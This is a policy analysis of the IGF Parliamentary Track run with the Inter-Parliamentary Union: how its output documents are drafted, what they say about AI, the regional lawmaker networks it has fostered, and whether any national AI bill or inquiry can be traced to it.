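# The IGF Parliamentary Track and national AI lawmaking: influence and limits

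## What the Parliamentary Track is and what it has said about AI

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers discuss internet and digital policy. It takes no binding decisions. Since 2019 its secretariat has run a programme for members of parliament, the Parliamentary Track, with the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. The track holds sessions at the annual forum and at regional forums modelled on it, and each year it ends with an output document, a list of non-binding recommendations. Artificial intelligence has become a regular subject of the track, but it remains an open question whether these discussions have influenced national laws.

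### The forum behind the track

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which ended in Tunis in November 2005 with the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society*. In paragraph 72, which IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF* reproduces, the summit asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a "new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside governments. The forum's first task was to "discuss public policy issues related to key elements of Internet governance", and it has no powers beyond discussion. Global oversight bodies were also proposed in 2005. According to BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide*, the drafters deliberately kept the forum separate from those proposals, and paragraph 77 made it neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding.

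For twenty years the forum's mandate ran for fixed terms, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015. On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum when it adopted Resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), without a vote. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* lists the other changes. The Secretary-General is to propose sustainable funding, the forum must report every year to a UN commission on science and technology, and it should draw in more governments and more people from developing countries. None of these changes lets the forum make binding decisions. Some states had wanted a separate segment for governments, while others feared that it would weaken the meeting's mix of participants. They settled on a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". CADE points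 out that parliamentarians already had their own track.

### From Berlin to Nairobi

According to the IGF's own history, the Parliamentary Track began in 2019 with a single meeting of parliamentarians in Berlin on cybersecurity, the digital economy and human rights. One round table followed in 2020, on trust during the pandemic. In 2021 the programme grew to include online sessions in the months before the Katowice forum, where the track ran for two days under the theme "Legislative approaches for a user-centric digital space". In 2022 the organisers added a symposium at the African IGF ahead of the annual meeting in Addis Ababa, and by 2023, the year of the Kyoto forum, they were also holding sessions at the European, Asia-Pacific and African forums.

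The themes from 2019 to 2023 were about cyberthreats, trust and users, and none mentioned AI. A Kenyan participant in the closing session of the 2025 track similarly recalled that members had come for years to talk about technology in general, and had begun to hear about AI only "in the last few years".

The IGF gives the track three objectives: to build cooperation among members of parliament across regions and with other groups, to raise legislators' awareness of internet governance, and to develop their capacity. Passing laws is not among them. Since 2023 the organisers have also promised "more action-oriented outputs", without saying what action would count. The IGF's 2024 invitation asks parliaments to send members of the relevant committees and those who work on digital affairs, who in many parliaments would handle an AI bill.

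The next annual forum meets in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, under the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, reports that the organisers expect over 9,000 participants from more than 165 countries (APC, 2026). The IGF's schedule, published on 5 December, lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms (IGF, 2026), so parliamentarians will be a small part of the event. The track's year began in March, when the IGF and Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies held a regional parliamentary summit in Montevideo (IGF, 2026). As of 6 December, the members due in Nairobi had not yet met.

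### How an output document is made

Staff write the first draft. At the Riyadh forum in December 2024, Andy Richardson of the IPU and Celine Bal of the IGF Secretariat chaired the closing session. According to the transcript, IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2024), Richardson told members that a draft had gone out earlier that afternoon, based on their discussions the day before and that morning. Some members had already replied by email, but Richardson acknowledged that others might not have seen it yet. Members then suggested changes from the floor while the two officials took notes, and the transcript records no vote before the session closed.

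The 2025 track, at Lillestrøm outside Oslo, gave members a little longer to review the draft. It was circulated in the morning and the closing session came at the end of the afternoon, though members spent much of the time between in other meetings. In IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2025), again a transcript, Richardson reports "a strong consensus" in the feedback and proposes to accept the additions that members had sent in. There were also requests to remove references to the IGF, to taking part in international processes, and to civil society. Richardson said that these did not match the majority of views in the discussions and invited anyone who disagreed to explain. Nobody did, and the transcript again shows no vote, so in practice the drafting staff judge whether there is consensus, after only a few hours.

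Requests that members make from the floor appear in the final texts, sometimes almost word for word, so the documents are not purely the work of staff. In Riyadh, an Argentine speaker complained that the draft treated inequality only as a gender gap and omitted disinformation, cybersecurity, data governance and sustainability. The preamble of the IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2024) includes all of these, along with inequalities in labour markets. Another speaker wanted a minimum code of ethics for technologies, based on human rights, that all countries could use; this is now clause 1d. In 2025, an Algerian speaking for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean raised reservations about national sovereignty, and the preamble of the IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2025) notes that each parliament regulates the digital space within "its own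 legal, cultural and societal frameworks". One member with a clear request can evidently add a sentence to the document. That is a strength of the process, but also a reason not to read any given clause as the settled view of the world's parliaments.

In 2024 the organisers presented the finished document at the forum's closing plenary. They also committed to informing the speakers of the IPU's member parliaments and to bringing it before a world conference of speakers in Geneva in July 2025. The 2025 document was to go to all national parliaments, and the IGF's programme page describes it as one of the formal outputs of that year's forum. The clauses open with "Call upon" and "Invite", as in a UN resolution, although the IGF as a whole has "no negotiated outcome", as the European Internet Forum puts it.

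Follow-up is weak. In clauses 7 and 8 of the 2024 text, members invited parliaments to report on progress and obstacles, and asked the IGF and the IPU to compile the answers for the next forum. The 2025 text has no matching request to national parliaments. Its reporting requests are addressed to the IGF, the IPU and UN bodies, and chiefly concern digital inclusion and how parliaments carry out the IPU's 2024 resolution on AI. One attendee at the 2025 closing session asked whether anyone would review the points in six months. An Egyptian participant at another IGF wanted a table of what had been done, and said of the documents, "we don't know what they're going to do with it in our Parliaments". Richardson answered that the responsibility was shared but that members were the central figures, since they could raise questions and move the agenda in their own parliaments.

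### What the documents ask for on AI

The 2024 document is more direct. Its preamble describes AI as "too important not to regulate" and too important to regulate badly. In clause 1b, members call on parliaments to work with their governments towards agreement among UN member states on an international framework for governing AI. Clause 1c asks parliaments to exchange information about how they are revising their AI laws, and clause 1d adds the code of ethics. Several broader clauses apply to AI without naming it. Clause 2c encourages neighbouring countries to explore common rules and laws that work across borders, 3f supports "agile approaches to lawmaking", and 3g calls on parliaments to prepare for future technologies such as quantum computing and neurocomputing. Clause 6b asks the IPU to report on what parliaments have done about its AI resolution and its guidelines on parliaments' own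 use of AI.

Hardly any of this is guidance on what to put in a bill. Clause 1b is about diplomacy, and a parliament could satisfy clause 1c by answering a questionnaire.

By June 2025 the subject had shifted. The sessions at Lillestrøm dealt with disinformation, cybercrime, elections and the protection of vulnerable people online, and AI enters the resulting document mostly through those doors. The preamble names deepfakes, algorithmic bias and the energy that AI systems consume. The call for a UN framework on AI has gone. In its place are some requests that a drafter could use:

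- Clause 2f asks parliaments to set standards of algorithmic accountability and transparency for digital platforms.
- Clause 2g asks them to support ways of showing where content comes from, such as watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal in machine-made text, images or sound.
- Clause 5c asks them to keep AI development in line with climate commitments, including the Paris Agreement.

Clause 5d repeats the wish for agile and anticipatory governance. Two further clauses on AI are addressed to platforms rather than parliaments. In clause 4f, members encourage companies to build AI tools that detect online harms, and in 4i they ask companies to give researchers preferential access to data and processes from generative AI systems. A parliament could turn the request in 4i into a legal duty, but members did not ask for one.

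The two documents cover several international debates about AI: a possible UN framework, human rights and ethics, deepfakes and the state of public information, the accountability of platforms, energy use, and the wish of smaller countries to legislate in step with their neighbours. Neither mentions loss of control (the possibility that people could no longer correct or shut down an advanced system), frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day), testing models before release, weapons or copyright. The closest either text comes to these subjects is clause 6e of the 2025 text, which encourages parliaments to contribute to the AI Impact Summit. That summit is a later meeting in the series that governments began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with frontier risks as the main subject.

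The silence is more likely to come from how the documents are written than from ignorance. Staff summarise what members discussed, and the sessions were on other things. The IGF's reading list for parliamentarians does include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the IPU's calendar has had an event called *Extreme risks from AI*, subtitled "the parliamentary role in setting limits". The 2025 document is an incomplete guide to what members heard that week and at the regional sessions. The IPU and the UN Development Programme held a session on AI regulation, with examples from the European Parliament, Egypt and Uruguay, the day after the track had closed and members had commented on their text. At the West African forum in Abuja that May, members were scheduled to discuss AI's effects on labour and surveillance, and whether their national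 laws were ready for AI.

### What would count as influence

"Influence" can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others. The easiest is attention and training, where members go home knowing more about AI and caring more about it. Next are lasting networks of lawmakers who keep working together between forums. Bills and inquiries, which put the subject formally before a parliament, are harder to achieve, and enacted law is the hardest. The track's stated objectives cover attention, training and networks, so it shouldn't be faulted for having passed no statute. But a claim that it shapes national AI law has to be judged on bills, inquiries and statutes.

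Three kinds of evidence can support a claim at any of these levels. The best is a participant's statement that the track led them to introduce a bill or set up a committee, because it directly addresses their motive. But conference guests tend to speak well of the event out of courtesy, so a statement that names a particular bill is far stronger evidence than general thanks.

Shared wording is useful evidence of influence when it is distinctive, but wording on AI seldom is. The idea for a watermark requirement in a national bill could come from clause 2g, or just as easily from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which already requires providers to mark synthetic content. Wording can also pass from national politics to the track. If the member who proposed the code of ethics in Riyadh had already been promoting one at home, the same phrase would appear in both places, but it would have come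 from the member's own country.

The order of events is the weakest evidence of the track's influence. If a parliament took up AI after its members attended a forum, that shows almost nothing by itself, since the 2025 document already refers to "many initiatives" on AI under way in parliaments around the world. The IPU counts 189 national parliaments, so some AI bill will follow every meeting of the track, whatever the members said there. A bill, law, inquiry or committee counts as traceable follow-up only if a document or a participant links it to the track.

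## The case that it works: regional networks of lawmakers

The track's organisers and returning members mostly defend it as a source of training and contacts. They expect laws to come later, through the members. In the IGF's *Parliamentary Track Presentation* (2025), the Secretariat lists the track under capacity development, alongside travel support and schools on internet governance. Speakers on the opening panel of the Montevideo summit in March 2026 went a little further, presenting the track as an "important bridge between global digital governance processes and domestic legislative work", according to the IGF's *4th Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026).

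The argument starts from the premise that most legislators gain little by learning about technology. Kenneth Pugh, a senator from Chile, told the 2025 track that nobody marches for the digital agenda, that it wins no votes, and that colleagues had called the work a waste of time. A forum gives a member in that position some basic knowledge and a few contacts in other parliaments who have tried to write the same law. When a bill comes up two years later, the member knows what to ask the government's experts and whom to phone. The forum could help in this way without being named in the statute.

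Some members do describe it working like this. In the IGF's *From dialogue to action* (2025), the rough captions of the session where Pugh spoke, Amira Saber, a member of Egypt's parliament, said that exchanging experience was "extremely important, especially for legislation". She seemed to connect a first draft bill in Cairo with lessons from members in Africa and elsewhere, but the captions are garbled here and don't name the bill. Abel Pires da Silva, a former committee chair in Timor-Leste's parliament, argued that smaller countries have little capacity to develop legal frameworks on their own, so they need help from others and rules that fit together across borders. The captions often omit surnames, which Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Session 4 From Dialogue to Action* (2025) supplies.

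That is also why so much of the case depends on regional networks. Neighbouring countries tend to share languages, legal traditions and markets, and their lawmakers can meet more cheaply than a global group can.

This kind of defence is hard to refute, because if no law has followed, it may be too early. But if it is right, other signs should appear before any law does. The networks should last from one forum to the next, members should use them between forums, and some attendees should later handle an AI bill.

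### Africa

Parliamentarians founded the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance (APNIG) in Lilongwe, Malawi, in July 2022, at the end of a two-day symposium held with the African IGF. The IGF's *Digital Policy Symposium* (2022) reports that 30 parliamentarians from 20 countries attended, while APNIG reports more than 30 from over 20. Neema Lugangira of Tanzania became the network's chair. The symposium's takeaways cover data protection, cybersecurity, digital trade and local domain names, but do not mention AI by name.

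Adil Suleiman of the African Union admitted in 2025 that the founders had been "really nervous" about whether the network would last, so they gave it a fixed place at the African IGF and added some training. The African School on Internet Governance has also helped. Peace Oliver Amuge, who works with the school, said that over 40 members of parliament had attended it in three years. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Uganda, reported that the Ugandan parliament had launched its own internet governance forum, and appeared to link it to a recommendation from APNIG. If so, the network has led to at least one new institution inside a national parliament.

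By May 2025, when the African track met in Dar es Salaam, AI had its own session. The IGF's *Parliamentarians Empowering Africa's Digital Future* (2025) reports that over 20 members from 16 countries attended, somewhat fewer than in Lilongwe. Two researchers from Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, led the discussion, which ended with a suggestion that parliamentarians review their existing laws and "consider drafting an Artificial Intelligence Bill". The global output documents of 2024 and 2025 contain no request as direct as this. The organisers published a full report and a one-page list of policy recommendations.

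West Africa has a separate network, the West African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance (WAPNIG). It dates from July 2024, when the West African IGF (WAIGF) held its first parliamentary track in Dakar. According to WAIGF's *West Africa IGF 2024 Regional Parliamentary Track* (2024), the founders filled seven posts with members from six countries and made Senator Shuaib Afolabi Salisu of Nigeria the chair. They listed AI among eight areas of concern, alongside digital taxation and the loss of jobs to technology. They also wanted members to report on the current law in each country.

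The network has met every year since. WAIGF (2025) counts 25 members and legislative advisers from nine countries at the Abuja meeting of May 2025, although Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary declaration on digital governance in West Africa* (2025) gives ten countries. In their declaration, WAPNIG members promised to encourage ethical and transparent AI and to work towards harmonised digital laws across the region. WAIGF (2026) reports "25+" parliamentarians and legislative representatives from "8+" countries at the Freetown meeting of May 2026. The network is holding steady but not growing, and since both totals include advisers, fewer than 25 legislators may have attended each meeting.

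### What the Freetown communique asks for

WAPNIG's *Communique* (2026), which members adopted by consensus on 15 May, groups its calls to action by who should carry them out. For AI, this grouping matters more than the general statements that come before it.

Members asked their own parliaments for four things:

- data protection laws, with authorities that have the power to enforce them;
- training in AI and digital technology for legislators;
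- tax laws that make digital platforms contribute to national revenue;
- ratification of the Malabo Convention, the African treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, and its adoption into domestic law.

This list does not include AI regulation. Members instead ask ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, to develop a common framework for data protection, platforms, cybersecurity and AI. They ask the network itself and the wider IGF community to collect and circulate model laws.

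Dividing the work this way is reasonable because a large AI company can ignore one small country's statute more easily than a rule that covers the whole region. Data protection is also a sensible place to begin, because a country with a working data authority already has an office that can investigate AI systems that use personal data. Members in Freetown cited Senegal's authority as the regional model. ECOWAS had already shown interest in regulating AI. Its parliament had held a seminar on AI in September 2025, where the speaker, Memounatou Ibrahima, called for a better regulatory framework, according to allAfrica's *West Africa* (2025).

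Still, the division gives national parliaments a reason to wait. The regional framework is only meant to "guide convergent national legislation", so each parliament would have to pass its own law afterwards. Members set no date for the framework. They also agree that AI systems used in public decisions need accountability rules, but they don't say who should write them. A year earlier, in Dar es Salaam, African members were advised to think about drafting an AI bill themselves.

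The Malabo request suggests that progress is slow. The takeaways from Lilongwe in 2022 already included encouraging states to ratify the convention, and four years later members of the West African network were still asking for ratification "as a matter of priority". Some states may have ratified it in the meantime, but ratifying a finished treaty is much easier than writing an AI law.

### Latin America

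The track took up AI early in Latin America. On 13 and 14 June 2024, the track and Argentina's Chamber of Deputies held a summit in Buenos Aires devoted solely to AI, with 30 parliamentarians from eight countries. The takeaways in the IGF's *Regional Summit of Parliamentarians* (2024) are more detailed on AI than either global document. They include rules against deepfakes in election periods, protection for intellectual property, systems that outsiders can audit, and obligations proportionate to risk. They also include a call for regulation that is urgent, precise, flexible, and good for innovation, but no guidance on what a legislator should do when these aims conflict.

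One takeaway from Buenos Aires was the need for continuous platforms for debate on AI. After a later summit in Chile, members returned to the idea in Montevideo on 24 March 2026. LACNIC, which manages internet addresses in the region, reports more than 90 attendees, including specialists and other guests. Members of parliament and parliamentary representatives from nine countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay) issued the Montevideo Declaration. Several also submitted summaries of bills and programmes from their own countries.

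The declaration sets up a Latin American and Caribbean Parliamentary Cooperation Platform on Digital Governance. Those who joined it committed to regular dialogue. The platform is meant to promote exchanges about laws, training for members and staff, discussion with companies and civil society, and a stronger regional voice in global meetings. It is also meant to encourage parliaments to look ahead, and the declaration recommends bodies such as committees of the future, which study long-term change. The declaration does not require members to introduce an AI bill, report on progress or meet by a certain date, so follow-up depends on them, as it does at the global forum.

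The platform's activity since then is hard to see. The IGF's *Parliamentary Summit* (2026) lists a website and a mailing list. The organisers shared the summit's results with the IPU at its 152nd Assembly and intend to present them in Nairobi. No later meeting, paper or joint position by the platform has come to light. That is weak evidence of inactivity, since members could be using the mailing list privately, but eight months is long enough for a busy network to have left some public trace.

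Some of the same people have also been active in other networks. ParlAmericas (2026), an association of parliaments in the Americas, scheduled a discussion of AI regulation for September, moderated by Rodrigo Goñi, the Uruguayan deputy who had hosted the Montevideo summit. Since 2023 it has also run a Digital Caucus, where members compare digital laws. The founders of the new platform anticipated this overlap and described the platform as a "network of networks" that should work with existing bodies and avoid duplication. If a Latin American AI bill ever borrows from a neighbour's, the overlap will make it difficult to tell which network the idea came through.

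### Other regions

No standing network of this kind has turned up in Europe, Asia-Pacific or the Arab states, though one may well exist. The IGF programme says only that interested parliamentarians are "welcome to join" the 2025 European forum, while the African and West African forums that month had full programmes for them. Europe may need the track less, since Members of the European Parliament have already negotiated an AI law with their neighbours. Brando Benifei, one of the law's lead negotiators, explained at the 2025 forum how the EU was applying it.

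The Arab states have some access through Africa, since Egyptian members take part in APNIG, but the Gulf states have no such route. Munir Ibrahim Suroor, a member of parliament from Bahrain, asked the 2025 session how countries across the Gulf and the Middle East could cooperate more deeply. The moderator thanked him and moved on to the next speaker.

The Montevideo platform has "Caribbean" in its name, but none of its nine founding countries is a Caribbean island state. The ParlAmericas Digital Caucus does cover the Caribbean. Even on the Latin American mainland, parliamentarians have shown little interest in the IGF. Raúl Echeberría, who leads an association of internet companies there, said in 2025 that few parliamentarians came to the regional and national forums.

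### How solid the networks are

The three networks linked to the track differ a good deal in what keeps them going.

| Network | Staff | Outside support | Meetings | Link to relevant committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNIG | A member of parliament became secretary in 2022 | African Union, UN, German development agency GIZ | At the African IGF, from 2022 | Organisers of the 2025 African track sought members of technology committees |
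| WAPNIG | Secretariat of two named people | Members thanked Smart Africa, AFRINIC and German partners in 2026 | Yearly, 2024 to 2026 | Chair also heads a Nigerian Senate committee on technology |
| Latin American and Caribbean platform | None named in the declaration | IGF Secretariat and Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies organised the launch | "Regular dialogue", without dates | Not specified |

WAPNIG comes closest to what the track's defenders describe. Salisu chairs the Nigerian Senate's committee on information technology and cybersecurity, the chair of the equivalent committee in Nigeria's lower house was on the 2025 programme, and the deputy chair of Sierra Leone's technology committee spoke in Freetown. People in those posts are well placed to start or slow an AI bill. It is safe to say only that APNIG still existed in mid-2025.

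None of the three has published a budget, and the African networks rely on donors. Suleiman thanked the UN and GIZ for their support and described the African Union as "very limited in terms of resources". Parliaments sometimes pay for their members to attend. The Congress of Peru (2026) authorised one of its members to attend the Montevideo summit, and its officials requested air tickets for the trip. A parliament that spends its own money on a meeting evidently sees some value in it, which is harder to infer when a donor pays.

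Technology companies also do some of the teaching. Staff from Meta led one of the four sessions in Dakar, where members founded WAPNIG, and staff from Yango, a ride-hailing and technology company, led another on regulating digital platforms. The WAIGF summary recommends going back to Meta for deeper training, to give members more insight "when passing bills, laws, and regulations". At the African IGF in 2025, Google and the UN Economic Commission for Africa offered a course on AI's economic potential called AI Sprinters, and the Freetown programme also included an "AI Sprinter" workshop. Legislators need to hear from the companies they regulate, but a network with little money of its own can't easily turn down a free course or commission a different one. The companies don't seem to have won members over on taxes, at least. In Dakar one member pressed Meta to reinvest some of its African revenue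 in the continent, and two years later the network called for laws to tax the platforms.

The more serious weakness may be that the networks depend on so few people. Alhagie Mbow of The Gambia was APNIG's first deputy chair and then WAPNIG's coordinator. Celine Bal of the IGF Secretariat moderated the session that founded WAPNIG, and two years later helped lead the workshop that launched the Latin American platform. Elections make the problem worse. Nalwoga said that CIPESA now works with parliaments as institutions because nobody knows whether the same members will return, and a Costa Rican member made a similar point in Montevideo about a country that bars consecutive re-election. Guilherme Canela of UNESCO wanted more training for parliamentary staff, who stay when members leave. But a departure isn't always a loss. Lydia Akanvariba of Ghana, WAPNIG's first treasurer, had become a government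 minister by 2025 and still spoke at the network's meeting in Freetown.

There is little sign that lawmakers exchange information between meetings, as the argument for these networks requires. In June 2025, nearly a year after the members in Dakar had planned to share reports on their laws, Salisu asked the IGF Secretariat for an online portal. Salisu was about to work on Nigeria's cybercrime act and wanted to know whether any other parliament had done something similar, a question a working network should be able to answer. An IPU official replied that the IPU already published a monthly summary of parliaments' work on AI. By 2026 the organisers in Freetown were still calling parliamentary engagement "often episodic", and WAIGF's *West Africa Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance 2026* (2026) lists a strategy document with a plan for training and coordination among the meeting's expected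 results.

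## Whether any AI bill, law or inquiry can be traced to it

No AI bill, law or inquiry has been clearly traced to the Parliamentary Track. The closest case is a draft law in Egypt. Its sponsor, Amira Saber, belongs to APNIG and has spoken about learning from other parliamentarians, but treats the European Union's AI Act as the main model. In most other countries, the only link is that a parliament took up AI after some of its members attended an event.

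Many parliaments would have taken up AI without the IGF Parliamentary Track. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports "dramatic recent growth in parliamentary attention" to AI.

### Egypt

Saber introduced what she calls the first draft bill on AI governance in Egypt's parliament, and dates it to March 2024. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), a paper from the Egyptian free-expression group AFTE, cites a press report of 24 May 2024 on the bill and its 24 articles. *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a monthly updated online tracker from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, gives June 2024 for what is almost certainly the same bill. The dates may refer to different steps. All three precede the Riyadh forum of December 2024, so neither of the output documents that discuss AI can have shaped the original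 text.

The bill would classify AI systems by risk and act against deepfakes and biased algorithms. It would also encourage investment, partly through sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Saber also wanted to give Egypt's Supreme Council on AI authority to hold every ministry to account. Sixty members of parliament supported the bill, according to Digital Watch's *High-Level Dialogue* (2025).

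The case for a link to the track comes from the 2025 forum, where Saber praised APNIG and then turned to the bill. Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Session 4 From Dialogue to Action* (2025), which is clearer here than the IGF's own captions, quotes Saber as saying "I learned a lot from the space which had the EU Act", and also mentions contributions from parliamentarians in Africa and elsewhere. If "the space" means APNIG or the IGF, a participant has linked a particular bill to the track, and the bill counts as traceable follow-up.

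"The space" may just mean the AI legislation that already existed. At a session on AI regulation the next day, the moderator asked whether parliaments were shaping their own policies or looking at other people's. Saber replied that the bill had depended on many sources because "it was in the space in legislation", according to captions from the Internet Governance Forum (2025). Here the phrase sounds like it refers to a field of law rather than a meeting. In the same session, Saber called the EU Act the main reference and mentioned courses and interviews taken before drafting, but did not say who ran them.

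The timing is also uncertain. APNIG had existed since July 2022, so Saber could have learned from its members before writing the bill, but no known attendance list or statement places her in the network or at the track before March 2024. The OECD's *Amira Saber*, an undated biography, shows that she has also taken part in the Global Parliamentary Network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes its own AI principles.

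The bill has not become law. As of the IPU's update of 25 April 2026, four committees were reviewing it jointly. The government may pass a bill of its own first. The head of the House's communications committee said in August 2025 that ministers had prepared a new draft, and AFTE reported in July 2026 that they were still working on one. AFTE also found that Egypt's state AI centre had consulted companies, technical experts and government bodies, but not parliament. If the government's text passes instead, it may not reflect whatever Saber learned from other parliamentarians.

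### Argentina

In Argentina, the order of events suggests a possible link to the track. The Chamber of Deputies hosted the track's AI summit in June 2024. In July, Congress received Bill 3900, which would create a federal AI observatory. From August to October, the Chamber's science and technology committee held several round tables where entrepreneurs, researchers and officials discussed how to change the law for AI. Two more bills followed by the end of the year, one on the use of AI by providers of goods and services and the other on a committee of both houses to oversee AI regulation. Congress received Bill 2130, which proposes a comprehensive legal framework, in May 2025. In April 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union still described the AI bills in both chambers as under review.

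The round tables match the summit's call for continuous debate on AI, but a chamber that offers to host a two-day AI summit presumably has members who already care about the subject, and they could have organised the round tables without the summit. Domestic politics explains at least one item on the list, a draft resolution to ask the Ministry of Security about its new AI unit.

The IPU lists no Argentine AI bill from before July 2024. That would strengthen the case for the summit's influence if the list were complete, but the IPU first compiled it in February 2025 and mostly describes work still in progress, so an older bill that had lapsed could easily be missing. The case also lacks a sponsor or a committee record that mentions the summit.

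### The Montevideo submissions

Annex II of the IGF report on the Montevideo summit of March 2026 is a better test because members describe their own work there. It contains eight submissions, and no member credits the track in any of them.

| Submitted by | Measure | Influence or help mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Marcela Pagano, Argentina | Package of bills on AI, algorithms, digital identity and other technologies | Standards from the OECD, the EU and UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body |
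| Johana Obando, Costa Rica | Bill 24.484 on AI | None |
| Dania González, El Salvador | Laws on AI, cybersecurity and data protection | None |
| Jadyel Alencar, Brazil | Child protection law of 2025 and a bill on the digital economy | Academics, civil society, companies and government |
| Kattia Cambronero, Costa Rica | Bill on digital services, with no specific AI rules | Experts, ministries and companies |
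| Alfredo Pariona, Peru | Bill for a ministry of science and technology | None |
| Marina Femenia, Mercosur Parliament | Human rights guidelines for national AI laws | Public consultations |
| Dolores Martínez, Argentine Senate | Plan for the Senate's own use of AI | Universities, companies and international bodies |

The form had headings for objectives, lessons and recommendations, but not for where the idea came from, so a member could have had help from the track and not mentioned it. Still, Pagano used the lessons heading to recommend building in international standards from the design stage, and named three sources for them. The members were also guests writing for the organisers' report and had good reason to be polite about the programme. That none of them credited the track is modest evidence against its influence.

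The Montevideo summit cannot have influenced the two strongest AI measures in the annex, because both predate it. El Salvador's assembly adopted its AI law, which created a national AI agency, in February 2025. A Costa Rican committee was already discussing Obando's bill and two others in January 2025, and participants at that meeting wanted the three merged. The Buenos Aires summit of June 2024 may have come early enough to influence both measures, but neither González nor Obando mentions it.

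The Montevideo report gives one example of the kind of borrowing between parliaments that the track's defenders have in mind. Costa Rica took inspiration from Chile's committee of the future for its own efforts to bring long-term thinking into parliament. A Costa Rican member said these efforts had already produced three legislative initiatives, including a bill on the right to be forgotten and another on neuro-rights, which protect people's brain data and mental privacy. But the report doesn't connect the borrowing to the track, and Chile's Senate runs a well-known yearly event on the future that could have spread the idea just as well.

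### Uruguay

Rodrigo Goñi, the deputy who hosted the Montevideo summit, has described outside influence on Uruguay's AI policy, which has led the country to hold back on regulation. At the 2025 forum he said that parliament had passed only a very general framework, with the support of all parties, and would develop regulation slowly with companies and academics. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* (2025) summarises the argument as a plan to watch what larger jurisdictions did first. A small country that wants investment has a good reason to wait. Goñi did not say that he learned this caution from colleagues at the track. If he did, the track influenced Uruguay's policy in a way that counting bills would not show.

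Uruguay has two narrower bills, both on deepfakes. The lower house passed one in December 2025 against sexual deepfakes made without consent. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, and it still needs a vote of the full Senate. The other, still in the lower house, would restrict deepfakes of candidates during election periods, with an exception for parody and satire. Members in Buenos Aires had called for election rules of this kind, but so had many other people. Latvia's parliament made election deepfakes a crime in May 2024, a month before the summit, and Singapore's passed a law against them that October.

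### Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal

At the Riyadh forum, Senator Catherine Mumma of Kenya, an APNIG member, said the network was looking to develop a model law with minimum standards for digital governance, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #51 Code and Constitution* (2024). Six months later, in June 2025, Kenya's National Assembly adopted a motion calling for a regulatory framework on AI. In February 2026, the Senate began debating an AI bill that would create a regulator and classify systems by risk.

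Only the order of events connects Mumma's plan to either measure. Mumma doesn't sit in the chamber that passed the motion, and the IPU does not name the sponsor of the Senate bill. She also belongs to the IPU's working group on science and technology, so even a bill she had written herself could owe more to that group than to APNIG. A published model law would make any influence much easier to trace, since anyone could compare it with the Kenyan text. No finished version has been found, and in May 2026 members of the West African network were still asking for a collection of model laws.

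The link is weaker still in Nigeria. In December 2024 the House of Representatives gave a second reading to a bill that combined four AI proposals, and in April 2026 the bill was still with House committees. Akin Rotimi, a House member, sponsored *A Bill for an Act to Regulate the Development, Deployment, and Use* (National Assembly, 2024), which may be one of the four. Salisu, WAPNIG's chair, sits in the Senate, and the plans Salisu described to the track in 2025 were about cybercrime and data protection. However, the AI bill still has to go through the Senate, where Salisu could influence it as a committee chair.

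Senegal has the closest match in name. Its National Assembly has set up a cross-party Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance and Artificial Intelligence, in which members and technical specialists work on AI ethics, data governance and cybersecurity. Some connection is likely, because "Internet governance" is the IGF's own term and WAPNIG's founders met in Dakar in July 2024. But the IPU does not say when the Senegalese network was founded or who proposed it. If it is older than WAPNIG, the regional network may have learned from Senegal. The Senegalese network is also a forum for discussion, and the IPU lists no Senegalese AI bill.

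Uganda's parliamentary internet governance forum has a firmer link to the Parliamentary Track, though it is not an AI measure. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA credited an APNIG member with registering the forum, and said that it had 31 members and that the deputy speaker had attended its official launch. It is the clearest traceable follow-up so far, and a useful standard for judging the AI cases, none of which has testimony this specific.

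APNIG has made broader claims. In the description of its booth at the Kyoto forum, it advertised "success stories" from its first year, along with national and regional bills on technology, but named no particular bill (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2023 Village Booth #80 African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance*, 2023).

### What the IPU tracker can show

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) tracker is the broadest evidence available. IPU staff collect information from parliaments on bills, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and debates about AI. The tracker covered 37 parliaments in June 2025 and 67 countries by 25 April 2026, and now covers 68. Some of that growth probably reflects better reporting. At the 2025 forum, the moderator of the session on AI regulation invited any parliament missing from the list to contact the IPU official responsible for it.

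No entry in the April 2026 version credits the IGF. The EU AI Act comes up most often as an influence. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that the Act has affected legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye, and that it inspired the general AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024. It probably influenced Bahrain's bill too, since a member of Bahrain's upper house told the 2025 forum that the country had used the European law as a benchmark and made its own version simpler. The upper house unanimously approved the 38-article bill in April 2024, but the lower house was still reviewing it two years later.

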